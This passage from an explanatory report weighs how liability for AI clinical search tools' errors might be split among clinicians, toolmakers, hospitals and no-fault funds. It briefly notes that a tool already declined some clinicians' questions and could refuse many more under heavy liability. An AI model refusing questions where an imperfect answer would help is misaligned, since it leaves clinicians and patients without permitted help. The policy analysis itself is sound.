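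The federation is now reconsidering its approach. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes plans for a report and for recommendations or model guidelines that state boards could adopt. The workgroup will cover decision support but will concentrate on AI that works with little or no physician supervision, so literature search may not be a priority.

### Do clinicians take the blame for systems they don't control?

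*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, a component that draws heat away from a machine. The clinician absorbs liability for the AI's recommendation but has little control over how the system produced it. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, England, described himself in the paper's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink".

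The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a similar idea. The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Brand (2026), in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*, gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Brand asks whether Uber's engineers, its safety managers or the officials who allowed the tests were responsible. The car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

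Lawton and colleagues expect something similar in medicine because the clinician is the easiest party to sue. A patient who sues the software company has to find and prove a defect in a system that few people understand. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer can usually pay. But the employer's liability depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault, so a doctor who pays nothing can still be blamed. Clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and some may decide it is safest to stop using the AI.

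The comparison with cars has limits. Lawton and colleagues point out that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. A physician choosing a blood thinner usually has time to look up the label. Physicians have real control over errors that are easy to check but very little over what the search missed, so "liability sink" is a fair description only of the second kind of case.

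One objection to shifting blame away from clinicians is that it weakens their motive to check. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues that making AI companies liable would encourage them to design safer products. By the same reasoning, removing liability from clinicians could make them less careful. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, asks for companies to share doctors' liability, not for doctors to be freed from it.

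There is little direct evidence on how liability affects checking. Fear of a lawsuit probably wouldn't have helped the physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, who read the source passages and were still misled by some. Such fear might persuade a doctor to open a source they would otherwise ignore, but time and knowledge still limit what they can find. This is a reason to keep clinicians responsible for the checks they can feasibly make rather than for every possible error.

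*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) also recommends redesigning the tools to reduce the risk to clinicians until product liability law changes. Instead of recommending a treatment, an AI could predict the results of each option or highlight relevant information for the doctor and patient to discuss. A search tool that summarizes trials without choosing a drug already comes close to this. But it still decides which trials to include, so the redesign would do little to prevent it from omitting relevant ones.

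### Should toolmakers answer for faults that clinicians can't detect?

The main statement of this view by American doctors is in the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution that reprints the association's AI policies. The association says liability should encourage those best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm to do both. It also says physicians shouldn't be liable for a product's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. The association's Jesse Ehrenfeld told TechNation that it was inappropriate to place liability for an algorithm's output solely on the physician.

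Toolmakers can fix a fault for all users at once. They also have information that clinicians lack, such as which journals the tool can't read and how often users report wrong doses.

However, the policy is unclear about search tools. It requires developers of "autonomous" clinical AI to accept liability for system failures and carry insurance, but physicians who use a search tool still make the decision themselves. Another passage, on misinformation, doesn't use the word "autonomous" and covers content that AI tools generate. This probably includes a wrong summary, but the policy doesn't explain how to divide liability when the physician was careless too.

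The phrase "reason to know" causes a bigger problem. Most physicians have heard that LLMs make things up, so the policy protects almost no one if this general awareness counts. If only a specific warning counts, such as a notice that the tool confuses two doses of apixaban, a physician who never opens a source could claim protection. A better test would be whether a reasonable check would have revealed the particular error.

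Medical Protection wants the UK to make AI companies strictly liable for defective products, as the EU is doing. It gives the hypothetical case of a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and has recently had diarrhea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, her general practitioner (GP) agrees, and she needs surgery for a bleed. Medical Protection accepts that the GP is responsible for the prescription but argues that the developer should be liable too. This seems right because the AI system gave dangerous advice. But diarrhea and vomiting can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a GP who knew about them also had reason to question a higher dose.

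Two US Senate bills differ sharply on developers' liability. Under the AI LEAD Act, whose text is on congress.wiki, a patient claiming defective design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That would be easy to prove if the tool didn't check whether its references existed, but much harder if its search missed a trial. The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, while doctors would remain liable for how they used the AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*.

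Greater liability could also make the tools less useful. UpToDate's tool already declined to answer some of the clinicians' questions in the NYU study. A company that had to pay for every error might make its tool decline many more, including questions where an imperfect answer would have been better than none.

### Should hospitals answer?

A hospital can compare products, negotiate contracts and notice when several doctors report the same error. In England, hospitals already carry much of this responsibility. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) states that National Health Service (NHS) trusts using AI will have a non-delegable duty of care, which means they remain responsible even if they hand the task to someone else.

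NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, thinks claimants are far more likely to pursue the treating organization than the AI developer. Its negligence cover applies even when employees use AI in ways their organization hasn't approved, provided they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. This protects doctors financially and gives the patient a defendant who can pay, but doctors can still face professional discipline.

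The argument is much weaker when the hospital didn't choose the tool. Doctors often sign up for OpenEvidence themselves, and a small private practice has no committee to test software. The American Medical Association's policy is narrower. It says that whoever requires doctors to use an AI system should be liable if that requirement prevents the doctors from reducing the risk. A hospital that permits a tool has less control over each answer than one that builds it into every patient's record and pressures doctors to follow its advice.

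Hospitals can't realistically check every answer either, but they can reasonably be responsible for choosing a tool with published test results, training staff and acting on reports of errors. Under the federation's 2024 policy, organizations that select AI tools should similarly give physicians performance reports and review the tools regularly.

### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply?

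The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The American Medical Association uses a similar principle, mainly to argue for more liability for developers. But if a doctor could have caught an error by glancing at the label, the same principle would place responsibility on the doctor.

The US judge Learned Hand offered a way to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Someone is negligent if they don't take a precaution when

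B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and checking the decisive claim takes two minutes, so B is $5. If that claim is wrong in 2% of answers and the check always reveals it, checking is worthwhile when a wrong claim would do more than $250 of harm on average (5 / 0.02). For a blood thinner it clearly is, but for a question about teaching materials it probably isn't.

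If the toolmaker adds software that catches four-fifths of these errors before the doctor sees them, the decisive claim is wrong in 0.4% of answers, and the threshold rises to $1,250. The doctor can reasonably check less often but should still check the blood thinner. These figures are invented, and courts rarely calculate negligence this way, but the example shows why a clinician's duty to check should depend on both the tool's quality and the stakes.

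According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK commission also wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to share responsibility, each with distinct duties, and wants contracts to state how the manufacturer and provider will each control risks. Otherwise, the commission warns, frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The MHRA says a government response will follow.

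If everyone is partly responsible, each party can blame the others, and the patient may have to sue all of them. Specific duties, such as "check that every cited paper exists before displaying the answer", reduce this problem more than vague ones such as "ensure safe use".

### Should patients have to prove fault?

An injured patient needs money for care whether or not anyone was careless. Under a no-fault scheme, a fund pays people injured by their treatment without requiring a finding of negligence. New Zealand has such a scheme, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. Under strict product liability, the patient doesn't have to prove negligence either, but still has to prove that the product was defective.

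Lawton and colleagues describe a related proposal by Smith and Fotheringham, who argue that it isn't fair to hold only clinicians liable. Clinicians and software companies would instead pool the risk through insurance that covers damage related to AI, although such a scheme could still require proof of fault before it paid.

Search companies could pay for a no-fault fund through a charge on each question. OpenEvidence's records imply about 28 million questions in June 2026, or 336 million a year at that rate. If one question in a million led to an injury, and the average payment were $250,000, the fund would cost $84 million a year, or 25 cents per question. At one injury per 100,000 questions, the charge would be $2.50 per question, which a free service would struggle to pay. Nobody can set a sensible charge yet because the true injury rate is unknown.

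A fund wouldn't remove every dispute, because the patient would still have to show that the error caused the injury. It could also make everyone less careful. To prevent this, the fund could charge higher fees to companies with more errors and leave medical boards to discipline careless doctors.

### Three errors compared

An invented reference, a misread paper and an omitted trial call for different precautions. The table shows what each party could do about them.

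| Party | Invented reference | Real paper misread | Key trial omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Look up every reference automatically, at almost no cost per answer | Have a second model compare each claim with its source, which is cheap but imperfect | Test searches against systematic reviews and license more journals, which is expensive but helps every user |
| Hospital | Test a sample of references before approving the tool, in a few hours | Collect reports from staff and look for repeated errors | Have librarians search for evidence on common questions, which takes hours per question |
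| Clinician | Search for the title, in about a minute | Read the source of the decisive claim, in two minutes or more | Run another search, which can take from minutes to hours and may still miss the trial |

The toolmaker's check is clearly the most efficient way to catch invented references. If clinicians had spent one minute per question looking for them, they would have spent about 467,000 hours on June's 28 million questions, repeating a check that software can do. A clinician who relies on an invented trial for a risky treatment has still been careless, but the product should never have displayed that trial.

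Responsibility for a misread paper is more evenly balanced. Software can compare claims with sources, and GPT-4 did this about as well as a doctor in the SourceCheckup study. But the clinician knows things about the patient that weren't in the question. If the summary gives the apixaban dose for a leg clot when the question was about a different disease, the toolmaker should have matched the dose to the disease, and the clinician should have compared it with the label. A busy clinician has a much better excuse for missing a subtle overstatement of a trial's result on bleeding.

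An omitted trial is the hardest error for clinicians to catch, because nothing in the answer reveals it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Clinical Evidence Summarization Needs to Ensure Trustworthiness*, describe a model that must summarize ten studies when only eight are publicly accessible, and warn that it may fill the gap with speculation. The toolmaker can at least find out which sources are unavailable and tell users, but it may not be able to foresee that the ranking will leave out one important trial among hundreds of papers.

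The choice between the five approaches would change who answers for each error.

| Approach | Invented reference | Real paper misread | Key trial omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers for everything | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician, despite having little chance to notice |
| Toolmaker answers for faults clinicians can't reasonably detect | Probably the clinician, since a title search would reveal it | Toolmaker if the error was subtle, otherwise the clinician | Usually the toolmaker |
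| Hospital answers | Hospital, if it supplied the tool | Hospital, if it supplied the tool | Hospital, if it supplied the tool |
| Whoever could have prevented it most cheaply | Toolmaker | Clinician for an obvious mismatch with the patient or label, toolmaker for most others | Toolmaker if better searching would have found it at reasonable cost, otherwise nobody |
| Compensation without proof of fault | Fund pays if the error caused harm | Fund pays if the error caused harm | Fund pays if the error caused harm |

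If toolmakers were responsible only for faults that clinicians can't detect, clinicians would have to answer for invented references, which are easy to detect but are also the errors that toolmakers can prevent most cheaply. Assigning responsibility to whoever can prevent an error at the lowest cost avoids this problem. But under that rule, a patient harmed by the omission of a trial would get nothing if nobody could have found the trial at reasonable cost. A no-fault fund would compensate these patients, and it could cover only such cases to limit the expense.

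### What would make this work in practice?

Dividing responsibility requires a record of what the clinician saw. NHS Resolution advises organizations to record which AI tools and versions they use, and the specific literature a tool points to, particularly if patients use it. It also recommends recording how clinicians considered the output and why they followed or overrode a recommendation. A search tool's log should contain the question, the full answer, the passages retrieved and the sources the clinician opened.

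Armitage thought it unnecessary to keep transcripts of appointments once a clinician had approved the AI's summary. Search logs are more important, because the clinician was present at the appointment but didn't see the tool choose its sources. A record of which sources a doctor opened would help defend one who had read the right trial and count against one who had read nothing, so doctors would still have some reason to check. But the logs could also contain private information about patients, and doctors may dislike a product that records every source they ignore. Hospitals would need to strictly limit who can read the logs.

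Users also need somewhere to report errors. Some respondents to the UK commission didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, best known for reports of medicine side effects, also accepts reports about medical devices. Respondents called for a central national system that could detect patterns across hospitals. It should include search tools that don't count as medical devices, or it would miss many literature search errors. The American Medical Association also opposes "gag clauses", which stop users from disclosing flaws or patient harm, and wants whoever imposes or enforces one to be liable for any harm.

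Published error rates would help courts decide how much a clinician could reasonably rely on a tool. The American Medical Association wants developers to disclose validation results, known limitations and the origin of their training data. Companies that make search tools should report invented references, unsupported claims and missed studies separately, on questions that outsiders chose, because a single accuracy score would be of little use. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose team advised on the RISE Act, wrote on X that a company could avoid the bill's disclosure rules by accepting liability, VentureBeat reports. A wealthy company might do this to keep damaging information private.

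Contracts could shift some of the cost of errors to AI companies without new laws. NHS Resolution advises healthcare organizations to require AI manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree on how the organization would recover money after a claim. OpenEvidence's 2025 terms instead required users to cover the company's costs. An individual doctor can't do much about such terms, but a hospital system deciding whether to connect the tool to its patient records can negotiate. A company's promise to pay is useful only if its insurance would cover the claim, so the hospital should ask to see the policy.

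A legal safe harbor could presume that a physician acted reasonably if they opened the source of the claim that decided treatment, checked any dose against the drug label and recorded both steps. They would not be liable for a trial the AI omitted or an error those checks couldn't reveal, but they would still be liable for ignoring an obvious mismatch between the evidence and the patient. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, suggests a broader framework for when clinicians may, must or must not rely on AI. It separates what clinicians should know about a system before using it from whether they can interpret its output afterward.

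The main danger is that clinicians would click on a source just to gain protection from liability. Requiring them to write a sentence about what they found would make this harder but add paperwork, so this requirement should apply only to high-risk decisions. A safe harbor for clinicians should come with liability for toolmakers or a compensation fund. Otherwise, an injured patient whose clinician did everything right could get no compensation.
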